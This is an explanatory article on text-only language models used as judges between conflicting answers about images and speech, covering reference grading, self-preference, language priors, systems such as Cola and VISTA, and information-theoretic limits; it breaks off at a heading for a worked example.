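# Text-only models as judges of answers about images and speech: independence, self-preference and shared errors

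## What a text-only judge is asked to do

A text-only judge is a language model that chooses among several answers to a question about an image, a recording or other material, without access to the material itself. It is used when several models with access to the material give different answers. The judge receives only the question, the answers, and sometimes the answering models' descriptions of the material.

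Suppose two vision-language models, which take images as well as text, receive a blurred photograph of a water meter and the question "What is the reading of the water meter?" One answers 740.15 cubic metres and the other 746.15. A language model acting as judge then gets the question and the two readings, but not the photograph, and must pick one. Both readings have a sensible unit, a plausible size and the same number of decimals. They differ in a single digit, which the judge cannot check against the photograph. The photograph is the input, the two readings are the candidates, and the models that wrote them are the candidate models. A perceiving judge would also get the photograph.

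Models misread instruments in this way. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (FlagEval team at BAAI, 2025) tested 18 models on photographs of gauges, clocks, rulers and meters, after removing blurry ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the unit right on 96.2% of the real photographs but the value right on 30.7%. Newer systems do far better on still pictures. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reported 93% success on Google's own instrument-reading test for a model that zooms into the picture and runs code to measure proportions. Its predecessor scored 23%. By July, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) had widened the testing to ten types of instrument.

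Models still disagree, though. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) showed four frontier models videos of moving gauges. On one clip of a turning dial, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the needle, Gemini 3 Pro reported no movement, Gemini 3 Flash reported the needle moving too slowly and GPT-5.3 Instant gave erratic values. All four had read the dial correctly before it began to turn. A text-only judge would have to choose among their answers without seeing the video.

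Items like this clip, on which the candidate models give different answers, make up the disagreement set. These are the only items where the judge's choice affects the final answer, so a judge's accuracy over a whole benchmark can look good even when the judge contributes very little.

### Judges and the models they judge

Using one language model to assess the output of others is called LLM-as-a-judge, a name Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

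A judge can work by pairwise choice or by scoring. In pairwise choice, it reads a question and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In scoring, it reads one answer at a time and gives each a number, and the highest number wins. Comparing every pair of *n* candidates takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgments, which is three for three candidates and 45 for ten. Scoring takes only one judgment per candidate, but it can miss small differences between two answers. A judge that scored the two meter readings separately would very likely give them the same score.

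The order in which answers are shown also affects the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. Those models are long out of date, but when candidates are hard to tell apart, it is still sensible to ask the judge twice with the order swapped and accept a winner only if it wins both times.

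The models that produced the two readings are largely language models. In the common design, an image encoder turns the picture into numerical features, and a projection layer maps them into the space the language model uses to represent pieces of text, or tokens. The language model, here called the backbone, then processes everything as one sequence. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) writes this sequence as *z* = [*z*ᵛ; *z*ᵗ; *z*^q], for visual tokens, accompanying text and question. The visual part can be long. A photograph of 2048 by 1024 pixels takes up 2,678 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, according to *VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Many speech models have the same layout, with an audio encoder in front. A text-only judge receives such a sequence without the visual tokens *z*ᵛ.

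Greater language ability does not obviously make up for weak perception. The FlagEval team tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and image encoders of equal size. The models correctly answered 14.6%, 11.7% and 14.5% of the questions on real photographs, respectively. The largest also answered "10:10" on 73% of real clock pictures. That answer comes from a language prior, which is a model's expectation based on the question's wording and general knowledge, before it processes the input.

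If a text-only judge is asked the question directly, it can only predict an answer from its language prior. It might well predict 10:10 for a clock, and its prediction for a particular water meter would be close to arbitrary. The main argument for using such a judge starts from the fact that it has no reading of its own to favour.

### Three different jobs

A text-only language model may do any of three jobs when it judges answers about images or speech. In this section, *q* is the question, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the candidate answers.

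- Grading against a reference answer: the judge reads *q*, one candidate *a* and an answer *r* already known to be correct, and decides whether *a* agrees with *r*.
- Choosing among bare answers: the judge reads *q*, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and nothing else.
- Choosing with reports in hand: the judge reads *q*, the candidates, and for each candidate a text *d* in which the candidate model describes the input or argues for its answer.

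The judge does not see or hear the input in any of these settings. In grading, someone has already examined the input and recorded the part that matters in *r*. With reports, the candidate models have described what they think they perceived, which may be wrong, and the judge can check whether each description fits the answer attached to it. In a debate, the candidate models can also attack each other's descriptions. A judge of bare answers has only the answers to work from, which in the meter case are two numbers.

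*Cost-Aware Vision–Language Model Arbitration for Fabric Structure Recognition* (2026) describes a judge that can see the image. A small image classifier sorts fabrics into 14 classes and passes the image to a vision-language model when its confidence falls below 0.55, or when its top two classes are a pair it often confuses. The vision-language model also receives the three leading candidates and a note on what to look for in each, such as diagonal thread crossings for twill. The shortlist makes the image easier to examine. A text-only judge given the same shortlist and notes would know what twill looks like but would not know whether this fabric matched the description.

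### Grading against a reference answer

Grading is a routine task, and text-only models are good at it. In *VisionThink*, for example, Yang and colleagues trained a vision-language model by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for every answer, but fixed rules could not grade open-ended answers reliably. One standard rule for questions about charts turns percentages into fractions and tolerates a 5% error. If the correct answer is 47, that rule rejects "47%" and accepts 46. Yang and colleagues replaced such rules with a language model that reads the question, the correct answer and the vision-language model's answer, and returns 1 or 0. They found no wrong verdicts in a check of 1,000 cases.

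They also explained that they left out the images because judging in text alone "avoids biases from visual content and the limitations of VLM performance". This is reasonable for grading, since whether "47%" means the same as 47 in answer to a question about percentages is a matter of language, and an image could only distract. But it would be a mistake to apply the same reasoning to a judge that has not been given the correct answer.

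Very small models can do this work. *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) uses a text-only language model with one billion parameters to mark final answers to visual questions. It settles disagreements among three vision-language models without this model, by going through the competing answers from most votes to fewest and accepting the first that has at least two votes and whose supporting visual evidence holds up.

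A speech example is easier to misread, because the judge does choose between two candidates. In *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave language models two faulty transcripts of a French recording and asked which was better. Where human annotators had been unanimous, GPT-4.1 agreed with them 94% of the time and Qwen3.5-35B 92%. Word error rate, the traditional count of wrong, missing and added words, matched the annotators' choice in 63% of cases and tied in another 23%. But the prompt also contained the exact transcript, so the models were grading both candidates against a reference. In the worked example (translated), the speaker says "it's to him self", and the judge compares "are to him self" with "it's uh to him-self". Without the exact transcript, nothing in the prompt would settle which words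 the speaker used.

How much of a judge's success comes from the reference? Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured it with the judge held fixed. They distinguish matching, where the judge asks whether a response is equivalent to a known answer, from verifying, where it asks whether the response belongs to the set of correct answers at all. Their yardstick was Scott's π, an agreement score that discounts chance:

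π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *P*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V3 scored 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference, well above the score of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, without it. On two sets of science and general-knowledge questions, more than 80% of the errors that strong judges made without a reference were cases where they accepted a wrong answer.

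Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when it was given a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve at least one of the problems it misjudged when asked separately, but the answers it was judging had misled it.

Those judges had the whole problem in front of them and could have worked it out, but a text-only judge of meter readings can't, because it doesn't see the meter. The comparison is not exact, since picking one of two answers is easier than passing or failing a single answer. Still, it gives no reason to expect a judge to choose between two readings without the image as well as those judges graded.

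A closer analogue is a judge that lacks the source material an answer should rest on. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges with and without that material, all of it text. In one example, a system was asked how much it would cost to add a second floor to a house. It replied that its retrieved passages did not allow an estimate, although one of them gave a price range. A judge that saw only the reply found no fault in it, three times out of three, but flagged the error when given the passages. On a larger benchmark, the judges were scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items passed, with 0.5 as chance. Scores ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and from 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The best judge without the source scored far below the worst judge with it, even though the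 judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

Kumar and colleagues also found that for news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, a judge did no better with a correct reference summary in place of the article than with neither (0.552 against 0.565). A reference can stand in for the input when the question has one short right answer, such as a meter reading, but someone must already know that answer. Benchmarks and training sets supply it, but people who ask models to read a meter don't already have the reading.

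### Cola: a language model as coordinator

*Large Language Models are Visual Reasoning Coordinators* (Chen, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) presents Cola, an early and influential method in which a language model chooses an answer using other models' reports on the image. Cola has two small vision-language models, OFA and BLIP, each caption the image and separately answer the question. A language model, FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters in the main experiments, then receives a single prompt. The prompt describes OFA and BLIP as two different models that provide clues, and lists their captions, the question, their answers and any multiple-choice options. Each caption and answer is labelled with the name of the model that produced it.

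Cola has two variants. For Cola-FT, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the coordinator for one pass through each dataset's training questions, with the correct answers as targets, and left OFA and BLIP unchanged. For Cola-Zero, they changed no weights and gave the coordinator either the prompt alone or the prompt preceded by a few solved examples.

The validation scores below are for A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require general knowledge as well as a look at the picture.

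| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BLIP alone | 50.8 |
| OFA alone | 54.8 |
| Average of the two | 56.6 |
| Cola-Zero, no examples | 65.4 |
| Cola-Zero, two examples | 70.4 |
| Cola-FT | 77.7 |

These gains are large, but they do not all come from judging between candidates, because the coordinator can give an answer that neither model proposed. Asked why people might sit at a spot that the captions place under umbrellas on a riverwalk, it used the captions and common sense to choose "to rest" after both models had answered wrongly. On OK-VQA, where the questions come without options, prompting alone barely raised the score (39.4% against 39.2% for the average), while fine-tuning raised it to 62.4%. Chen and colleagues note that fine-tuning also teaches the coordinator what form an answer should take, so some of that increase is probably due to format.

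The ablations, which removed or scrambled parts of the prompt, are more informative about judging. Removing the proposed answers lowered accuracy much more than removing the captions. Scrambling the names on the answers during training also lowered accuracy considerably. The trained coordinator had evidently learned when to trust OFA and when to trust BLIP. This information helps, but it concerns the candidate models' track records and would be the same whatever the picture showed.

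When the captions did not cover the point in dispute, the coordinator had only the answers themselves to choose between. In two published examples of this, it chose correctly, picking BLIP's answer once and OFA's once. In another, nothing favored either answer, and it picked BLIP's, which was wrong. In one case, neither the captions nor the answers mentioned the kayaking that the question was about, and Cola-Zero gave "OFA" as its answer.

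## The argument that a judge without perception is unbiased

The main argument for a text-only judge is that it has no reading of the water meter to defend, whereas a model that has looked at the photograph may simply pick the candidate that agrees with its own. Published work on separating language models from images contains parts of this reasoning, though usually as a reason for a system's design and not as a claim about judges. A reconstruction of the whole argument has four steps:

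1. A perceiving judge forms its own prediction of the answer.
2. It favours candidates that match this prediction.
3. A text-only judge cannot form a prediction about the input.
4. So a text-only judge weighs the candidates on their merits alone.

Step 4 does not follow, because a judge's own prediction is not the only thing that can distort its verdict. The order in which it reads two answers can also change its choice. The word "merits" is also ambiguous. The merit that counts is agreement with the photograph, which a text-only judge cannot check. It can only weigh merits that show in the text, such as plausibility, consistency and detail.

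It is also not obvious that favouring a matching candidate is a fault. If the judge has read the meter correctly, picking the candidate that agrees with it is just good judging. Suppose that exactly one of two candidates is correct, and that a judge always picks the one matching its own prediction, or tosses a coin if neither does. Let *p* be the probability that its prediction matches the correct candidate, and *w* the probability that it matches the wrong one. The judge's accuracy is then

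*p* + (1 − *p* − *w*)/2 = 1/2 + (*p* − *w*)/2

This judge does better than chance when its prediction matches the right candidate more often than the wrong one (*p* > *w*), and worse than chance when the reverse is true. If it read meters correctly only 30% of the time, and made the wrong candidate's exact mistake 5% of the time, it would choose correctly in 62.5% of cases, even though it always favors its own prediction. The same formula holds for a text-only judge that follows its language prior, so whether that judge beats chance also depends on how *p* compares with *w*.

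### Four meanings of "independent"

People who call a judge independent of the candidate models could mean any of four things:

- The judge wrote none of the candidates.
- The judge has not perceived the input.
- The judge has no answer in mind before it reads the candidates.
- The judge's errors are unrelated to those of the candidate models.

A judge that wrote none of the candidate answers can still perceive the input. In the water meter example, a third vision-language model used to judge the conflicting answers would make its own reading of the photograph.

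A judge can also favor an answer without having perceived anything. If the question is what time a clock shows, a language model may well treat 10:10 as the likely answer before it reads any candidate answers.

A judge with no expected answer can still repeat a candidate model's mistake. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that asks for the name of a park when the picture does not show the name. One candidate avoids naming the park, while the other gives a name and adds that it is inscribed on a bench. A text-only judge would not know the park's name. But if it learned in training to prefer a definite answer to an admission of ignorance, it will choose the invented name, and the same preference may be why the candidate model invented one.

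Withholding the image or audio from a judge guarantees only that the judge has not perceived it. A second opinion is useful mainly when its errors are unrelated to those of the first, and whether they are has to be measured. A text-only judge could share the candidate models' errors, while a judge that perceives the input could make unrelated ones if its training differed enough from theirs.

### Judges and their own answers

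The clearest evidence that a judge's verdicts depend on its own answers comes from text-only questions. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) examines how well a model can grade answers to questions it cannot answer itself. Krumdick and colleagues compiled 160 business and finance questions with answers by human experts, and added questions from MT-Bench after correcting its faulty reference answers. Human annotators marked 1,200 model responses as right or wrong. The study also recorded whether each judge answered each question correctly when asked directly.

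In their pairwise test, one response in each pair was correct and the other incorrect. Each judge received every pair in both orders, and if its verdict changed, the result counted as a tie. They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with the annotators. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and differs from Scott's π only in how it estimates it. Norman (2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments and found that kappa on MT-Bench was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement.

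The table gives kappa for pairwise choice. The first figure in each cell is for questions the judge itself answered correctly, and the second is for questions it got wrong.

| Judge | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 / 0.28 | 0.78 / 0.14 | 0.86 / 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.91 / 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.60 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.13 | 0.83 / 0.65 |
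| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 / 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.45 / 0.09 | 0.53 / 0.52 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges agreed less with the annotators on questions the judges themselves had answered incorrectly. The fifth, Qwen 2.5 7B, judged poorly whether or not it had answered the question correctly. This pattern fits the claim that judges favour answers matching their own, but it could also arise because some questions are hard both to answer and to grade.

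The middle column is more informative because the prompt includes the judge's own answer. Agreement rose substantially for every judge when that answer was correct and fell for every judge when it was wrong, although the falls were small compared with the margins of error. For GPT-4o, agreement was 0.28 ± 0.15 without a reference and 0.14 ± 0.17 with its own wrong answer.

Krumdick and colleagues also supplied references that people had edited to be wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.46 without a reference, 0.50 with a reference taken from another question, and 0.21 with an edited one. A wrong reference for the question being judged therefore shifts verdicts towards its answer, while an unrelated reference has little effect. But GPT-4o sometimes identified a reference as wrong and marked the response correct anyway, as it did when a reference swapped the definitions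 of annuities and individual retirement accounts.

But the prompts told the judges that the reference was always correct, so a judge that followed a wrong reference was partly obeying instructions. A perceiving judge's own prediction comes with no such instruction and may never be written down, so it probably influences the judge less than these experiments suggest.

Perceiving judges sometimes give verdicts that contradict their own predictions. In the park example, the vision-language model that Zou and colleagues used as a judge chose the invented name, but when they asked it the question directly, it correctly replied that the picture did not show the name. They report that such contradictions are common, though they support this with examples rather than a count.

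They found that the judges instead preferred the more informative answer, meaning the one that adds more explanation, facts or context to a minimal reply. They took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. They then compared each judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy when people preferred the other one. On one benchmark, accuracy was 59.0 percentage points lower in the second group for GPT-4o and 40.6 points lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they balanced the two groups, the judges were right only about 55% of the time. Giving the answers equal length reduced GPT-4o's gap to 44.6 points, so length explains only part of it.

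The claim that a perceiving judge favours whatever matches its own prediction is therefore too simple. In the park example, a judge that favoured the answer matching its own prediction would have chosen correctly.

The same study is also evidence against the conclusion that a text-only judge weighs merits alone. When Zou and colleagues removed the image, their judges' preference for informative answers grew stronger. The image had reduced this bias a little by giving the judges some way to notice that a detailed answer was false.

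### Answering visual questions without the image

Step 3, that a text-only judge cannot form a prediction about the input, is trivially true if it means a prediction based on the input. But for many of the questions researchers use to test vision-language models, the judge can still form a prediction about what the input shows without perceiving it.

MMMU is a benchmark of college-level questions, each with one or more images such as diagrams, maps or charts. *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?* reports that Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, answered 46.2% of 500 MMMU validation questions correctly without the images (uncertainty interval 41.9% to 50.6%). *MMMU* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives 22.1% for random choice and 26.8% for always choosing the most frequent option. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model that saw the images, scored 48.3%. Its backbone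 is smaller than Qwen3-8B, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much the images helped, but it shows how well a model can do using language ability alone.

The questions make this less surprising. One of them asks which group gave most support to the Grange, "represented by the standing figure in the cartoon". Anyone who knows that the Grange was an American farmers' organisation can choose "Western farmers" without seeing the cartoon. Another asks for the five labelled stages of a bacteriophage infection, and a model that knows the usual order can pick the option that lists it.

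Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, tried to remove such questions. They gave the MMMU questions without images to four open language models, ten times each, and dropped every question that at least three of the four answered correctly more than five times. They also produced a version with ten options instead of the usual four to make guessing harder. After a further review by human experts, 1,730 questions remained.

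Later models could answer many of the questions that this filter kept, even without the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave frontier models the 1,730 questions without the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 858 correctly (49.6%), GPT-5.1 answered 829 (47.9%) and Gemini 3 Pro answered 772 (44.6%). Asadi and colleagues describe their version as having four options. Yue and colleagues put random choice at 24.9% on four options, about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, and at 12.8% on ten. With the images, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0%.

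Some of this success may come from test questions that leaked into training data, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge. The source of the prediction matters little for a judge, because a model that memorized the answer or inferred it from the wording of the options already has a predicted answer before it reads the candidates.

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images and put them to multimodal frontier models without supplying the images. On average, each model confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. They call these descriptions mirages. A "text-only judge" is often a multimodal model that hasn't been given the image, so unless the prompt makes clear that the image is missing, the judge may compare the candidate answers with a picture it has made up.

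Mirages are also skewed toward particular answers. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose several kinds of missing medical image, including skin photographs and heart traces, 200 times each. Across all the image types, the model reported diseases far more often than normal findings, and melanoma was among its common answers. If it had to choose between "melanoma" and "harmless mole" for a photograph it had not received, we would have little reason to expect a neutral verdict.

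GPT-5.1 scored lower on MMMU-Pro when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt contained only the question. It did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. Telling a judge that it has no image may therefore weaken its reliance on a prior. The result also means that researchers who measure a model's prior by asking it to guess will tend to get an underestimate.

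Training can make the prior much stronger. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter text-only model on the public training questions of a large chest X-ray benchmark, with every image removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Without images, it must have learned which answers tend to go with which wordings in that benchmark. The fine-tuned version of Cola could have learned similar patterns, since its coordinator also trained on a benchmark's own questions and answers. A trained text-only judge's apparent good judgment could therefore partly come from familiarity with the benchmark.

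### Questions with no guessable answer

The best reply to this is that MMMU doesn't represent the cases where people would want a judge. Nobody can work out the reading of a particular water meter from general knowledge. Models without the image do very badly on questions like that, and step 3 is nearly true for such questions.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, ran eight open vision-language models on nine benchmarks with and without the images. The averages for five of the benchmarks show how much depends on the kind of question:

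| Benchmark | Kind of question | With image (%) | Without image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | College-level exam questions | 46.5 | 42.7 |
| CLEVR | Objects in simple synthetic scenes | 88.8 | 38.2 |
| InfoVQA | Facts from an infographic | 66.0 | 16.9 |
| CountBench | Number of objects in a photograph | 78.6 | 9.5 |
| RefCOCO | Describing a marked region | 73.5 | 1.6 |

CLEVR scenes contain only a few shapes and colours, so a blind guess is often right. Guessing is harder for a marked region of an ordinary photograph, which could contain almost anything. Similarly, the text-only model that scored 46.2% on MMMU scored 1% on a benchmark of questions about charts.

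Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, found a similar drop in accuracy. They took 540 images from 21 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each, some by reworking the original question and some from the image alone. Without the images, six open models answered between 1% and 9% of the questions correctly. On the original questions, removing the images reduced their accuracy from 40–69% to 5–9%. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers to the questions written from the image alone, but errors in those answers could hardly explain the drop on the original questions.

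These results support step 3 for a model that has to produce an answer. A judge has an easier task because it only has to choose between given candidates. A language model will usually be wrong if asked how many headsets are in a photograph it cannot see, but if the candidates are "4" and "61", it may reasonably rate 4 as more likely. A weak prior that seldom produces the right answer can still affect the choice between two candidates. Low accuracy without the image is therefore not enough to show that a judge is neutral. The two candidates must also be about equally plausible to it, as 740.15 and 746.15 are.

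A text-only judge can do better than chance between two bare answers only if something in the text makes one more plausible, and it is then relying on the kind of expectation that, according to step 3, it lacks. If nothing in the text favors either answer, the judge has no prior to distort its choice, but it also has no basis for choosing and will be right about half the time. Descriptions of the input can give it more information, but only what the candidate models put into words.

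The prior may also be least reliable on the disagreement set. Candidate models have language priors too, so they will often agree with one another where the prior is right, and those cases don't need a judge. They are more likely to disagree where the image contradicts the prior and only some of them detect the contradiction.

If a clock shows 2:50, one candidate model might read it correctly while another answers 10:10, as the largest model in the FlagEval team's test did for most real clock pictures. A text-only judge that also expects 10:10 will choose the wrong answer. In the formula above, *w* is then greater than *p*, and the judge does worse than chance. So a score of 46.2% on MMMU is evidence that the model often has a useful prior, but not that the prior would help it choose between conflicting answers.

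### VISTA: a reasoner kept apart from the image

VISTA, a system for answering questions about images, provides the best evidence that keeping a language model away from an image can reduce bias. Ye, Li and colleagues designed it to stop models from relying on shortcuts in a scene, and describe it in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025). In one of their examples, the question is whether some men are assembling parts of a building. The correct answer is no, but a vision-language model answers yes based on the scaffolding and work clothes, without checking what the men are doing.

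In VISTA, a text-only reasoner receives the question and can send short queries about the image to a vision-language model, called the sensor. The sensor receives the image and the current query, but not the original question, the answer options or the earlier exchange. It answers only simple queries, such as whether an object is present, what colour it is or how many there are. If a query calls for interpretation or outside knowledge, the sensor rejects it, and the reasoner has to send a simpler one. The reasoner may take up to 24 steps before it answers. Ye and colleagues trained the reasoner by reinforcement learning on 641 questions, rewarding only correct final answers, and left the sensor unchanged.

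The main test was SpuriVerse, a set of questions built around misleading cues in real images. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the sensor, VISTA scored 53.8% after training. Qwen alone scored 37.5% when it answered directly, 47.4% when it reasoned in writing first, and 44.5% after reinforcement learning on the same 641 questions. Before training, VISTA scored 46.3%, slightly below Qwen with written reasoning, so with this sensor the separation did not help much until Ye and colleagues trained the reasoner to use it. With a Llama sensor, VISTA beat every version of the vision-language model working alone even before training.

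Two further checks suggest that the restriction keeps misleading cues out. When Ye and colleagues let the sensor answer every query, the trained system's score on SpuriVerse fell from 53.8% to 51.4%. In a small sample of 30 questions, human reviewers found that 77% of VISTA's reasoning traces did not rely on the misleading cues, compared with 43% for the vision-language model.

The restriction lowers accuracy on ordinary questions, where the cues in a scene usually point to the right answer. On SeedBench, a set of questions about everyday images, VISTA scored 76.4% and the best version of the vision-language model scored 78.0%. When the sensor was allowed to answer any question, VISTA's score rose to 77.3%.

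Ye and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the restriction should reduce overfitting. If the reasoner makes at most *T* queries, and each reply is one of *k* possible strings, they bound the expected gap between the training loss and the true loss by √(2*T* log *k*). The bound is smaller when there are fewer queries or fewer possible replies. But they take losses to lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1, and the bound is already about 1.18 for a single query with two possible replies. In this form, the bound therefore puts no further limit on the gap, and the evidence for VISTA comes from the experiments.

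VISTA's reasoner differs from a text-only judge mainly in that it can query a sensor about the image. In one case the sensor repeatedly reported two people in a picture because it had mistaken sculptures for people. The reasoner queried it about what was in the image and how many sculptures there were, detected the conflict, and rejected the sensor's report. A text-only judge given two fixed candidate answers cannot make such queries. Even with these queries, the reasoner depends heavily on what the sensor perceives. When human reviewers examined 100 of VISTA's wrong answers, they traced 56% to the sensor and 28% to the reasoner.

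The sensor is also not given the original question, so it cannot shape its replies to support an answer. A candidate model is given the question and has usually settled on an answer by the time it describes the image. In the building example, it could support its "yes" by truthfully reporting scaffolding and men in work clothes. A text-only judge that read this report would receive the cues that VISTA's sensor is meant to filter out.

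## What can be decided from the candidates' text alone

Unlike VISTA's reasoner, a text-only judge learns about a particular water meter only from what the candidate models wrote. Suppose that one photograph shows 740.15 and another shows 746.15, and that for both photographs the first model answers 740.15 and the second answers 746.15. The judge then gets the same prompt for two different meters. If it gives the same verdict both times, it will be right about only one meter. If it picks at random, it will average the same score. A more capable language model would do no better, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two meters.

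*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) applies the same idea to voice assistants. It includes 130 scenarios in which the same words are spoken in two ways, and the right response depends on the delivery. A system passes a scenario only if it responds correctly to both versions. Language models that received one transcript for both versions necessarily scored 0.00. A pipeline that transcribed the speech first scored 0.05, and only because its transcripts of the two versions sometimes differed. The best system with access to the sound, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 0.35.

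### The information limit

The general principle here is the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let *x* be the input, *y* the correct answer, *m* everything the candidate models wrote, and *v* the judge's verdict. Mutual information, written *I*(*y*; *x*), measures how much knowing *x* reduces uncertainty about *y*. The candidate models produce *m* from *x*, and the judge produces *v* from *m*, so

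*I*(*y*; *v*) ≤ *I*(*y*; *m*) ≤ *I*(*y*; *x*)

Each step can lose information about the meter, and no later step can restore it. The judge can compare, summarise or reason about the candidates at length, but it can't learn anything about the photograph that the candidate models left out.

The judge's language prior about typical household consumption can help it choose between meter readings, but that prior would be the same whichever meter was in the photograph.

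*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses the inequality to compare one language model that reads a full context with a group of models that pass messages about it. The proof is that a model with the full context could write the same messages itself and apply whatever decision rule the reader of the messages uses, which would give it the same error rate as that reader. The lowest possible error rate with the full context therefore can't be higher than the lowest possible with the messages.

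A judge that perceives the image or speech could always ignore it, so an ideal perceiving judge is never worse than an ideal text-only judge.

The inequality limits how well a text-only judge can do, but it does not show which of two actual judges is better. Tran and Kiela point out that models often use a long or noisy context badly, and the inequality does not compare a badly read context with messages from models that read it well. *PACE* (2026) likewise limits the bound to cases where the single model's reasoning does not deteriorate over long contexts and both arrangements have the same reasoning budget. A vision-language model that misreads most gauges could well be a worse judge of two readings than a language model that knows which candidate model to trust.

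A text-only judge can also do worse than the text allows. In controlled tasks with synthetic data, *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguished between information lost in messages and the reader's failure to use what the messages contained. Language models sometimes had trouble even with complete messages.

### The best rule for a text-only judge

Bayes' rule shows how to make the best use of the candidates. For a question *q* and two candidates *a*₁ and *a*₂, the probability that an answer *y* is correct is

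*P*(*y* | *q*, *a*₁, *a*₂) = *P*(*y* | *q*) × *P*(*a*₁, *a*₂ | *y*, *q*) / *P*(*a*₁, *a*₂ | *q*)

The denominator is the same for every *y*, so it makes no difference to the choice. That leaves a weight for each answer:

weight of *y* = *P*(*y* | *q*) × *P*(*a*₁, *a*₂ | *y*, *q*)

*P*(*y* | *q*) is the language prior. The likelihood, *P*(*a*₁, *a*₂ | *y*, *q*), is the probability that the candidate models would give these two answers if *y* were correct. A judge that always picks the answer with the greatest weight is right at least as often as any other judge with the same information. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use this rule to combine true-or-false verdicts from several language models.

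The likelihood is simplest for a yes/no question when the candidate models err independently. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that model *i* is right, whichever answer is correct. Then

log odds of "yes" = log (prior odds of "yes") + Σ ± log (*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*))

with a plus for each model that answers "yes" and a minus for each that answers "no". A model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of log 9, more than two and a half times the log 2.33 of a model that is right 70% of the time. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, uses these weights for panels of judges and draws a surprising consequence: a judge that is right only 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because its vote counts in reverse. If all the models are equally accurate, the weights are equal and a majority vote is the best rule, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves for the case without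 a prior preference. When two equally accurate models disagree, their votes cancel and only the prior remains.

To apply the rule, a judge needs to know how often and in what way each candidate model errs. Li estimates this from questions with known answers, and Cola's fine-tuned coordinator learned it in training. A judge given two anonymous answers has only the prior and its general knowledge of how models err. *Can Generative Large Language Models Perform ASR Error Correction?* (2023) describes the same gap for ChatGPT, which corrected transcripts without the original recording or any knowledge of the speech recogniser's typical errors.

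When there are more than two possible answers, the kind of mistake matters as well as its frequency. If the meter reads 740.15, the second model read a 0 as a 6, and if it reads 746.15, the first model read a 6 as a 0. If one of these misreadings is much more common than the other, the judge has a reason to prefer one candidate, even though both are equally plausible as water consumption. This is one of the few ways a text-only judge could do better than chance in the meter case. Both candidates may also be wrong, and then a third answer could have the greatest weight.

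The simple sum of log odds also depends on independent errors. With independent errors, adding more models that are better than chance eventually brings the error rate down to zero. Turkmen and colleagues show that with correlated errors it levels off at

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where α is the accuracy of each model, ρ is the strength of a hidden factor that their errors have in common, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time with ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of them would leave an error rate of about 12%.

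### A worked example

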